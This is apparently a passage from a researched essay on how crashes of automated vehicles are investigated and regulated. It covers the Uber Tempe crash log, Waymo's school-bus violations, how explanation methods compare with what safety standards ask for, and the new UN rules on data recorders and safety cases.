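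Finally, someone other than the developer needs access to the evidence. Waymo supplied the human-driver comparison in the Santa Monica case, but the NTSB obtained video from the car and from a school's surveillance camera. In Austin, cameras on the school buses gave outsiders an independent record. Waymo changed its software, issued a recall, and told CBS News that its performance had improved materially (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). But the school district could show that violations continued, and had documented 23 in total by late January, as Blad reports. The dispute continued in November, when NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

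### Logging, interpretability and accountability

Logging meets only the first condition, and often only partly. The Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe had factory-installed recorders that kept between 8 and 15 seconds of data. One was meant to record the actions of Volvo's collision-avoidance functions, but it held no data on them because Uber's system switched those functions off whenever it was driving. Even a complete log may contain only a lot of numbers that nobody can connect to the reason for a decision.

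Interpretability helps to explain a decision, but it doesn't preserve the evidence. A person can easily understand a rule such as "stay 1.5 metres to the left of the brightest line", but if the car keeps no images, nobody can establish after a crash which line was brightest. With good records, an investigator can prove that a network drove through a red light even if nobody can interpret it, but the audit won't establish why it did so.

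Accountability concerns who must answer for a decision and bear its consequences. The NTSB's main report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that the agency does not assign fault or blame, and that US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. An audit can show that software discarded important information without settling whether the company or the person behind the wheel is liable. A court could also hold a company liable for a crash that nobody can reconstruct.

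### The log from the Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) on a lit street. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the street, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

The driving system was modular. It used radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to detect objects and label each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then gave most objects a goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally have the goal of continuing along that lane. From the goal and the object's earlier positions, the software predicted a path, and it planned the car's own movements to avoid a conflict. Investigators could reconstruct these steps from the recorded data:

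| Seconds before impact | Label given to the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
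| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB could explain these erratic-looking predictions from the system's design. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It needed those positions to work out which way the object was moving, so after most changes it predicted that the woman would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software combined the new positions with the goal for that label and predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would, though she was walking across it. Uber had not given the software a goal for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk, so even the correct label might not have led to the right prediction.

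At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman on the right. By 1.2 seconds, this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second so that the operator could take over or a false alarm could clear. Even without this delay, a car increasing its deceleration at 5 m/s³ would have needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, and only 1.2 seconds were left. Uber had also designed the system not to brake hard if doing so would only soften an impact. After the one-second delay, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39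 mph.

The log recorded labels, predictions and plans separately, so investigators could trace how one led to the next. They could rule out a failure to detect the pedestrian because the radar had detected her from about 350 feet away and the system had reported no sensor faults. The fault lay in how the software handled the detections and in the limits on emergency braking. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of these limitations, which it should have anticipated. Pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks are common enough that Uber trained its operators to expect them.

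Investigators also used the records to check the operator's account. She said she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no interaction. A camera inside the car showed her looking down for five of the last six seconds, and her phone account had been streaming a television show. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. This ranking makes sense for a test car with a human safeguard, but it would not fit the same software failure in a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

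Even this unusually detailed audit had gaps. The log records that the software labelled the woman a bicycle, but not what in the lidar data led to that label. The NTSB's account of the errors is also not quite consistent. One passage attributes both the wrong labels and the wrong predictions to the absence of a crosswalk. The later analysis attributes only the wrong predictions to the software not assigning her the goal of crossing the road, and treats the wrong labels as a separate failure in a difficult task.

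The investigators also depended on Uber, which provided a summary of the data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor information. The NTSB's automation group consisted of an NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff for the test programme and a senior adviser from Volvo. Involving companies is sensible because they often know their systems best, but it makes independent checks more important. The investigators compared Uber's data on the car's motion with the data from Volvo's recorders, and the two agreed. They could not check the labels this way because Volvo's recorders didn't contain them.

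Uber's test with the September software has a similar weakness. Uber reported that this version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Among other changes, the new version kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere and no longer delayed emergency braking. The test suggests that the new version as a whole would have prevented the crash, but it can't show which change made the difference. Finding out would require testing the original software with one change at a time.

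### What an end-to-end network would have recorded

Suppose a network like Kim and Canny's, extended to control the brakes, had been driving instead. Its log could contain the camera frames, the features from the convolutional head, the hidden state and the commands. At 20 frames per second, the last 5.6 seconds amount to 112 frames. With 12,800 features per frame, the log would hold more than 1.4 million feature values, none of them labelled "bicycle" or "stationary". A person could directly read only the images and the 112 steering and braking commands.

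An investigator could tell from the logged commands when the car began to respond, if it did, but not whether the network had failed to detect the woman, mistaken her for a parked vehicle or expected her to stay in the left lane. These may not be separate possibilities, because an end-to-end network doesn't have to detect objects and predict their paths in separate steps.

The investigator could learn more by erasing the woman from the recorded images and running the network again. If the commands stayed the same, her presence had made no difference to them. Further runs could remove only the bicycle, brighten the scene or paint a crosswalk under her feet. These tests have the same weaknesses as Kim and Canny's covering test, and even when they identify an input that mattered, they don't locate a faulty step. If the network brakes in the replay when it didn't on the road, the recorded images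 after that moment no longer match what the car would have encountered, and the investigator needs a simulator to continue.

A model that outputs a planned path would leave a better record. The log might show that the path ran through the place where the woman was about to be. If the model also had extra outputs for labelling objects, the log could include a column of labels like the one from Tempe. But Uber's software used its labels to predict objects' paths, so a wrong label affected what the car did next, while an end-to-end network's commands may not depend on such labels at all.

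Uber's engineers could also repair the fault by changing the rule that discarded earlier positions and checking that the software now kept them, whereas retraining an end-to-end network on recordings of people crossing away from crosswalks could change how it drives elsewhere. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the general trade-off: systems that use explicit symbols and rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, while learned ones typically scale better to complicated tasks. Readable intermediate results don't make a car safe, though in Tempe they made the death easier to explain afterwards.

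### What evidence the safety standards require

A crash investigator can work backwards from one event. Before a car goes on the road, its developer has to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, asked whether popular explanation methods can supply the kinds of evidence that such a case needs. The researchers, all employees of NVIDIA, drew on four publications:

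- ISO 26262 (2018) covers functional safety, meaning hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, such as a failed sensor.
- ISO 21448 (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality. It deals with hazards that arise although nothing is broken, because the system can't cope with a situation. Much of what went wrong in Tempe belongs here.
- ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles and treats explainability as a property relevant to safety.
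- AMLAS (2021) is guidance from the University of York, not an ISO standard. It takes developers through six stages of building a safety case for a machine-learning component.

From these, Priyadershi and colleagues derived 19 criteria for seven stages in the life of a driving system. The criteria cover hazard identification (four), safety requirements (two), data management (three), model development (one), verification (two), monitoring on the road (three) and incident investigation (four). They turned the text of a clause into something testable, then asked which explanation methods could satisfy it.

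The clearest example is the causal chain in ISO/PAS 8800. A triggering condition activates a fault or an insufficiency in the system, which causes an error in an AI component, and the error can spread until the car behaves dangerously. The Tempe crash fits this pattern. The trigger was a woman crossing with a bicycle away from a crosswalk. The insufficiency was that the software discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her. The resulting error was a wrong prediction of her path, which gave the planner no input that called for braking. Based on the ISO clause, Priyadershi and colleagues require an explanation to contain a directed path from the input condition to the hazardous behaviour.

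SHAP, which they describe as the most frequently used explanation method in research on automated driving, produces a ranked list of features instead. It calculates how much each feature contributed to a model's output. With two features, the contribution of the first is

φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

where v is the model's expected output when only the features in brackets are known. The formula averages the effect of learning feature 1 before feature 2 and after it.

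Suppose a model predicts how late a car will brake. With no information, it predicts a delay of 0.2 seconds. Knowing only how often an object's label changed raises this to 0.8 seconds, knowing the car's speed alone raises it to 0.3, and knowing both raises it to 1.1. The label changes contribute ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.7 seconds, and the speed contributes ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.2 seconds. Together they account for the full increase of 0.9 seconds, and label changes rank first.

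An engineer might conclude that the label changes cause late braking, perhaps because the software loses track of the object's movement. But weak sensor signals from dark, distant objects could cause both the label changes and the late braking. If nobody measured signal strength, both explanations could fit the same data and the same ranking. Keeping the object's earlier positions would solve the problem if the label changes cause it, but might do nothing if weak signals do. Even a more accurate ranking wouldn't settle which explanation is right, because a ranking doesn't show what causes what.

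Priyadershi and colleagues base this point on the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who distinguishes three levels of causal question. The lowest level, association, concerns what to expect after observing X. The next, intervention, concerns what happens if someone sets X to a certain value. Pearl writes the expected result of an intervention as E[Y | do(X = x)], which can differ from E[Y | X = x], the expected result after observing X = x. In de Haan and colleagues' example, a lit dashboard light means that the driver is braking, but switching the light on by hand doesn't slow the car. The highest level, counterfactual, concerns what would have happened in one particular case if X had been different. SHAP as normally used stays at the lowest level, but finding a root cause requires at least the second.

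### How the explanation methods scored

The researchers compared six methods, including SHAP and the saliency method GradCAM. They also scored counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, and the written reasons produced by vision-language-action models (VLAs), large models that take in images and text and output driving actions. They class the other two methods as causal. These are structural causal models, which represent causes as arrows between variables with an equation for each effect, and causal tracing.

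For each criterion, a method scored two points if its type of output can fully meet the criterion, one if it can partly meet it and none if it can't. Hazard identification has four criteria, for a maximum of eight points. An explanation must contain the directed chain, give the size of the effect, control for other factors that could produce a misleading association, and list the triggering conditions. Structural causal models scored 8, while counterfactual explanation, the best method without a causal model, scored 3. The gap is five points, or 62.5 per cent of the maximum.

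Priyadershi and colleagues consider causal methods necessary wherever this gap is at least 30 per cent. That rule also makes them necessary for incident investigation and data management, where the gap is 50 per cent. At the other four stages, methods without a causal model scored as well or better. For instance, SHAP can be suitable evidence for verification, and written reasons scored the same as structural causal models for monitoring on the road. Causal methods would still count as necessary at all three stages if any single score were one point lower.

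These scores measure the type of output, not its quality. A structural causal model whose arrows all point the wrong way still scores 8 of 8. SHAP could help find candidate causes even where it can't provide the required chain. The accuracy of the causal models remained an open problem after the paper's own trial on 1,996 driving clips.

They also assigned all the scores themselves. They plan to have outside experts repeat the scoring, which would be worthwhile because several criteria go beyond the wording of the standards. The most important choice was to read "causal" in Pearl's sense. A method designed to answer Pearl's second type of question will score well on a criterion that requires such an answer. They acknowledge that engineers may use "causal" for any well-reasoned account of how a failure happened, and that this reading would favour causal methods less.

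The Tempe investigation suggests that the broader reading is workable, at least for a modular system. The NTSB's reports rely on the log and a description of how the components fed into one another, rather than on a fitted structural causal model. The system's design already showed the causal links. An end-to-end network's design shows few readable links, so an investigator would have to establish them in some other way. The argument therefore seems right that a ranking alone can't explain how a failure developed, but it is much less certain that a structural causal model is the only adequate replacement.

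### What certifiers can do with an explanation

*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews conducted between January and March 2024 with 15 people who knew about explanation methods and certification. Interviewees had found these methods useful during development for exposing errors and biases and for checking whether a model's behaviour was plausible. They expected the methods to be much less useful in certification, where some thought explanations would hardly matter and others saw them as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification.

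Fresz and colleagues note that ISO 21448 recommends analysing whether a model's decisions rest on relevant data. A saliency map that highlights a shadow can reveal a fault, but one that highlights the lane markings is weaker evidence that the model has no fault. Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same decision. Interviewees doubted that anyone could measure explainability properly without at least testing explanations on users.

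Two interviewees raised a problem that affects every condition of an audit. Certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets a standard's requirements. They assume the evidence itself is correct, and no process exists for checking that. With conventional products, false evidence usually suggests carelessness or fraud, but an explanation method can give a false account of a network even when the manufacturer uses it in good faith. Either the manufacturer has to vouch for an explanation it can't yet guarantee, or certifiers need enough expertise to examine how the explanation was produced.

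Conventional testing also assumes that one test case can represent a whole class of similar cases, but another interviewee doubted that this holds for neural networks. If ordinary software brakes correctly for a pedestrian at 20 metres and at 30, a tester who can read the code may have good reason to expect the same at 25. With a neural network, it is hard to tell which cases are similar enough for one to represent the others.

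One expert suggested that certifiers might have to accept an AI system if it can be expected to reduce injuries and deaths overall. A fleet could meet this new audit criterion even if some of its individual decisions were indefensible, and an investigator couldn't tell from the log of a single crash whether the fleet met it.

The interviews are better evidence of the problems specialists encounter than of how common each opinion is, because Fresz and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks, and all of them came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The participants' scepticism is more striking because they had a professional interest in explanation methods. Some recommended using simple models that people can understand directly where possible, and some considered AI inappropriate for high-risk applications altogether.

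## Why these properties are demanded before deployment

If certifiers accepted any AI system that was expected to reduce injuries and deaths overall, as one of Fresz and colleagues' experts suggested, nobody would have to understand a controller's reasons. It would be enough to know how often its cars crash. People who demand more than this before deployment rely on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

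1. Road testing alone can't establish in advance that a car is safe enough.
2. Learned controllers can fail in situations that their training data didn't cover.
3. Knowing why a controller acts as it does helps engineers to predict and repair such failures.
4. Developers should therefore show that a controller is robust and interpretable before it goes into service.

This argument is a reconstruction, and researchers and regulators emphasise different steps. All four steps can be disputed, and some of the objections have become stronger now that robotaxis have driven many millions of miles.

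### How far a car must drive to prove itself

The best-known figure comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the 1.09 per 100 million miles on American roads.

If a car's death rate per mile is F, the probability that it covers n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. A clean record becomes convincing once a car that is only as safe as human drivers would be unlikely to achieve it. Kalra and Paddock set the limit at 5 per cent, which corresponds to 95 per cent confidence:

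(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need twelve and a half years. If one person died along the way, by the same reasoning the cars would need to drive about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years.

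Less serious outcomes are easier to measure because they are more common. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the first calculation gives only 3.9 million miles, which the test fleet would cover in about two months. Road testing before launch can therefore reveal much about ordinary crashes but very little about deaths.

The calculation also assumes that the cars stay the same, but developers keep changing their software. A document for a UN working group on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, treats a retrained model as a new version that needs validating again. Miles driven by the old version still provide some evidence about the new one, but only if the two behave similarly.

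No developer relies on road miles alone. A simulator can repeat a dangerous junction thousands of times overnight, and a test track can stage a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Both help, although a simulator only includes the hazards that someone thought to build into it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other methods alongside road testing, but their arithmetic gives no reason to prefer interpretability. Simulation or formal verification might fill the gap left by road testing just as well.

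### Waymo's crash record

Kusano and colleagues (2025), in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, but the company must report its crashes to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, so outsiders can check much of the comparison.

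These large differences weaken any claim that a car must be dangerous if nobody can fully read its controller. They are weaker evidence about deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human driving over that distance would be expected to result in 0.6 deaths, so a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a better than even chance of recording none.

A large fleet can now drive 275 million miles without difficulty. Waymo's 4,000 cars would do it in about 15 months if each drove 150 miles a day. But those miles would come after deployment, so passengers and everyone else on the road would already have borne the risk. A company with a new controller also could not rely on Waymo's record, because that record reflects Waymo's particular combination of software, sensors, maps and remote assistants.

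It is sensible for a company to start with a few cars and add more as crash evidence accumulates, and Waymo expanded gradually. But the first cars have no crash record yet, so the company needs some other justification for deploying them.

### Situations that the training data didn't cover

Some gaps in the training data are obvious and easy to fix, such as the lack of any examples of standing still in Kim and Canny's recordings. Rare combinations of familiar things are harder to anticipate.

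In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards, at an angle across two lanes. According to Waymo's account of the recall that followed, its software wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. It is unclear from the account whether a learned component or a hand-written rule was at fault, so the case is imperfect evidence about learned controllers. It does show that software able to recognize both vehicles can still misjudge how they move together.

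Like neural networks, rules written by programmers fail in unforeseen situations, as the Tempe crash showed, but an engineer can read a rule and look for the cases it leaves out. Collecting more varied data makes a network's gaps rarer but doesn't identify the ones that remain.

Developers can also restrict the car to an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as certain streets in dry weather below a certain speed. This keeps a car trained in California out of the snow. It offers less protection against causal confusion, in which a network relies on a misleading cue, because people define the domain in terms that make sense to them, which may not include that cue. For example, a domain described as "dry roads in daylight" includes cloudy mornings, when the network that learned to steer by the shadow of a crash barrier would have no shadow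 to follow.

Even listing the relevant road users is difficult. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), experts at a UN meeting in May 2026 considered a proposal from Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of other road users. Some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The draft rules already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and the experts postponed a decision on the definition.

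### Human drivers can't be read either

Knowing the reason for a failure clearly helped in Tempe, where Uber's engineers could change the rule that discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. In Phoenix, Waymo could trace the collisions to a wrong prediction about a towed vehicle and change its software. However, these are individual cases from systems with at least some readable intermediate results, so they can't be used to compare developers who could read their controllers with developers who couldn't.

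A more basic objection is that governments license people to drive after a short practical test, even though nobody can read a human driver's brain. Human explanations aren't especially reliable either, as the operator's account of the Tempe crash showed.

One reason to demand these properties before deployment is that a short driving test may reveal less about a neural network than about a person. An examiner can assume that a person who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. One of Fresz and colleagues' interviewees doubted that such assumptions hold for neural networks.

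Cars in a fleet also share their faults, unlike human drivers. If one human driver in 4,000 would handle a rare situation badly, a group of 4,000 drivers would include about one such person. If 4,000 robotaxis run the same software, and there is a 1 in 4,000 chance that this software handles the situation badly, the expected number of bad drivers is still one, but the actual number will be either none or 4,000. The two cars that hit the same pickup within minutes are a small example. Because one software repair can also reach every car, shared faults are a reason to look harder for problems before launch rather than to prefer human drivers.

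The two answers show that a driving test designed for humans isn't enough and that a developer needs another reason to expect the car to behave well in untested situations, but they don't show that people must be able to read the network.

### What the school-bus failures add

In December 2025, Waymo recalled software in just over 3,000 cars because it could let them drive past stopped school buses. Good average crash figures did not rule out this fault, because an illegal pass appears in crash statistics only if the car hits someone. If each illegal pass had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting a child, the 23 documented violations in Austin would add about 0.002 expected crashes to Waymo's total. No comparison of crash rates could detect so small an increase, but parents in Austin would still have good reason to want the cars to stop for school buses.

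The averages still matter, because if Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, taking them all off the road over this fault could lead to more injuries. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and the 23 violations can't be compared with their record without knowing how many buses Waymo's cars encountered and how often they stopped. A low crash rate can justify keeping a fleet in service, even though the fleet may still have a serious fault to repair.

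However, the case doesn't clearly support interpretability. Cameras on the buses exposed the violations without anyone having to look inside a network. In the January incident, better image recognition might not have helped if the software still deferred to the remote assistant's wrong answer. Investigators learned of that answer from a record, so the episode is better evidence for auditability than for interpretability.

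### Whether monitoring could be enough

People who favor judging these systems by outcomes could accept all this and still propose monitoring cars closely, counting traffic violations as well as crashes, and fixing whatever goes wrong. Doctors use some drugs because trials showed they work, although nobody fully understands how.

Monitoring would quickly detect an increase in common harms. A fleet that drives 600,000 miles a day would have about 14 reported injuries a month at the rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. If a software update doubled that rate, the company would have about 28, which would be hard to overlook. But even a doubled death rate would mean only about one death every eleven weeks, so several people could die before anyone could distinguish a dangerous update from bad luck.

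Near misses might give an earlier warning. GlobalAutoRegs summarises an analysis that the European Commission presented to a UN working group in October 2026. It used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, which means it would rate a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88.3 per cent of the time. The measure is useful, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms could still be false. A measure that works for distracted or tired drivers may also miss a controller that keeps a perfect distance but misreads a tow truck.

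The comparison with drugs also has a weakness. Patients agree to take part in a drug trial, which comes before general sale, but pedestrians haven't agreed to help test cars.

The argument gives good reason to require evidence of robustness before deployment, since monitoring can't protect the first people a fault harms. It also supports requiring auditability, because monitoring leads to repairs only if someone can find out what went wrong. Interpretability is a useful means to both, but the four steps don't show that every controller must be interpretable, so a developer with other strong evidence could reasonably ask why its network must also be readable.

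### What the new UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, a UN forum on vehicle rules, adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority checks a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. It covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) also has to suit countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

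Neither text relies mainly on a driving test. When the drafts came before WP.29 in March, Japan's representative explained that they depended more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The law firm Sidley describes these duties in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft GTR:

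- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities that covers the vehicle from development to use on the road. It includes periodic independent audits.
- The manufacturer defines the operational design domain and presents a safety case, with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. It has to show that its simulations are credible, and authorities may ask for demonstrations or further tests.
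- Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer monitors them, investigates safety-relevant events and reports them to the authorities.
- Each car has a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records safety-related data and protects them from manipulation.

The draft also regulates the driving itself. Among other things, it requires that the system "shall not cause a collision" and that it try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. Sidley notes that the draft sets no numerical performance thresholds and prescribes no particular technology. A manufacturer can therefore use a network of any size, as long as it can argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains.

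UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the required standard is at least that of a competent human driver. This leaves open how good such a driver is. Under a proposal for the accompanying guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers could choose between several methods, including comparison with a reference driver, and none would be presumed better. Waymo made a comparison of this kind after the Santa Monica crash. An auditor of such a comparison would need to examine the assumptions about the reference driver as carefully as the car itself.

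Parts of the regulation may also be hard to audit as written. In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a list of inconsistencies in Regulation No. 185, including requirements that lack specific assessment provisions and assessments that have no corresponding requirement.

### Not yet in force everywhere

Regulation No. 185 can enter into force no earlier than about 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft text on 30 July. It will be adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months. UN News wrote that the rules would enter into force in roughly one month, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) repeated this in July, but it was wrong for Regulation No. 185.

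GTR 26 takes effect differently, because the vote in June did not by itself place any duty on manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a successful vote formally establishes a global technical regulation at the UN. Each country then starts its own procedure to adopt all or part of it, and can notify the forum if it is unable to do so.

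### What the recorder keeps

The ITU (2021), the UN's telecommunications agency, uses a hypothetical crash to explain the need for a data recorder. A girl called Molly is crossing the road alone when an unoccupied self-driving car hits her, and nobody sees it. The ITU asks what data the public would expect the car to have kept.

The DSSAD keeps two kinds of records, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. It stores time-stamped events, such as someone switching the system on or off, the car leaving its operational design domain, or the system falling back to a safer state. Around a trigger such as a collision, it also records continuous data, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary from a British transport research company, lists further events that such a recorder can flag, including requests for a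 human to take over and severe system failures. These flags can confirm whether the software or a person was driving.

Shortly before the vote, drafters filled an important gap with an amendment, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that makes camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. They made the same correction to the GTR draft. The data must also be retrievable. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls for an electronic interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are in the car or elsewhere.

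A seven-second recording would have been long enough for the Tempe crash, since the radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Investigators would have had images of her crossing and a record of the car's movements. But the summary of the DSSAD guidance doesn't mention object labels, predicted paths or plans, which the NTSB needed to explain the crash. It doesn't mention a network's hidden state either. If this state isn't recorded, investigators might be able to replay a recurrent network's decision only if the recorder kept the same frames that the controller received and nothing from before the recording still affected the network.

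A car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone may not trigger this detailed recording. The manufacturer's duty to investigate and report safety-relevant events could still cover such a case, but outsiders might depend on the manufacturer to notice it.

### Recording a decision and explaining it

Sidley's account of the draft includes duties to make a safety case, test, monitor and record, but no duty to explain why a car made a particular decision. The manufacturer does have to provide "interpretive information" with the DSSAD data, but Sidley mentions this alongside standard data formats, which suggests that it helps outsiders decode the record rather than explaining the controller's decisions. There is still indirect pressure towards interpretability, because investigating an incident properly will often require finding its cause, and a safety case that doesn't explain how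 the system works might not persuade an authority.

Later discussions also suggest that the regulation does not specifically require explanations. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group examine end-to-end systems, because authorities have little insight into how these systems decide, their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident. These concerns closely match two of the conditions for an audit, being able to replay a decision and to locate its cause.

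Japan then collected views from governments and industry. According to GlobalAutoRegs, respondents agreed that explainability and root-cause analysis were important, but thought that Regulation No. 185 was generally applicable to end-to-end systems and that these systems shouldn't be a special case. Japan proposed to study explainability further as a basis for finding and correcting causes. This could lead to amendments or only to new guidance.

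Any amendment will take time, because the group responsible has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts and decides by consensus. Its proposals must also be technology-neutral, so it couldn't easily write a rule that applies only to end-to-end networks. It could require all manufacturers to identify the cause of a serious failure, whatever the design, and let them decide how readable their controllers need to be.

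### Guidance and the Dutch proposal

Authorities already have trouble judging learned systems. The proposal that led to the UN's working group on AI in vehicles warned that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop such systems (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *AI*). A guidance document on the new rules more generally is meant to suggest suitable evidence and encourage authorities to interpret the requirements in the same way. It adds no obligations (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), and WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

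In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed going further with an AI management system. Authorities would regulate how a manufacturer handles its data, develops and tests its models, controls changes and monitors the results. They wouldn't need AI test procedures for each product, and manufacturers wouldn't have to seek approval again for every model update.

Approving a manufacturer's development process is practical because an authority can't examine every new set of weights. A good process also makes the manufacturer more likely to keep the records an investigator needs. But an authority could approve the process without anyone understanding the model it produces. If manufacturers no longer need approval for each update, it matters a lot how strictly they validate it themselves and whether an outsider can check that they did.

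### The European Union, Britain, the United States and China

The EU had its own type-approval rules for automated driving before the UN vote. Under these rules, which resemble the UN's, the European Commission requires a safety management system, reports on data from cars in use, and documentation showing that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to vehicles mostly indirectly. Its duties for high-risk AI include automatic logging, robustness and enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output. But type-approved vehicles, which come under Annex I, Section B, are exempt from most of these duties. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes further vehicle rules concerning AI safety components. The Act could therefore lead to a transparency requirement in European vehicle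 law, but it doesn't directly oblige a carmaker to build an interpretable controller.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its safety standard on careful and competent human drivers and makes an authorised self-driving entity responsible for how an authorised car drives. According to a UK government policy paper, this entity may be the vehicle's manufacturer, a software designer or a joint venture between them. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

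Britain is also exploring whether UN rules could allow a driving system to be approved separately from the car. A software company could then go through one independent audit instead of one for each car model. Britain acknowledges in its paper to the UN group that companies might withhold information from each other and that legal responsibility could become unclear. Both problems could make it harder to reconstruct a crash.

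The United States helped write GTR 26, but Sidley thinks it "almost certainly will not" copy the text into national law. US safety standards have to be specific and objective, which doesn't suit a rule built around a manufacturer's argument. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance instead, and on 31 July 2026 it opened a consultation that is due to run for a year. Possible chapters of the guidance include safety cases, remote assistance and data recording, but none is specifically about explaining decisions. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would extend NHTSA's authority and replace the differing state rules.

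American companies have to report crashes. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew this requirement for three years, with lighter reporting focused on safety-critical information. This would save companies work, but outside researchers also use the reports to check claims like Waymo's, and dropping the wrong details could make those checks harder.

China helped draft the GTR and is writing a national regulation based on it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the Chinese version would contain additional and more detailed provisions. Manufacturers in China may therefore face more specific requirements than those in the UN text, but her reported remarks don't indicate whether any of the added provisions concern explanations.

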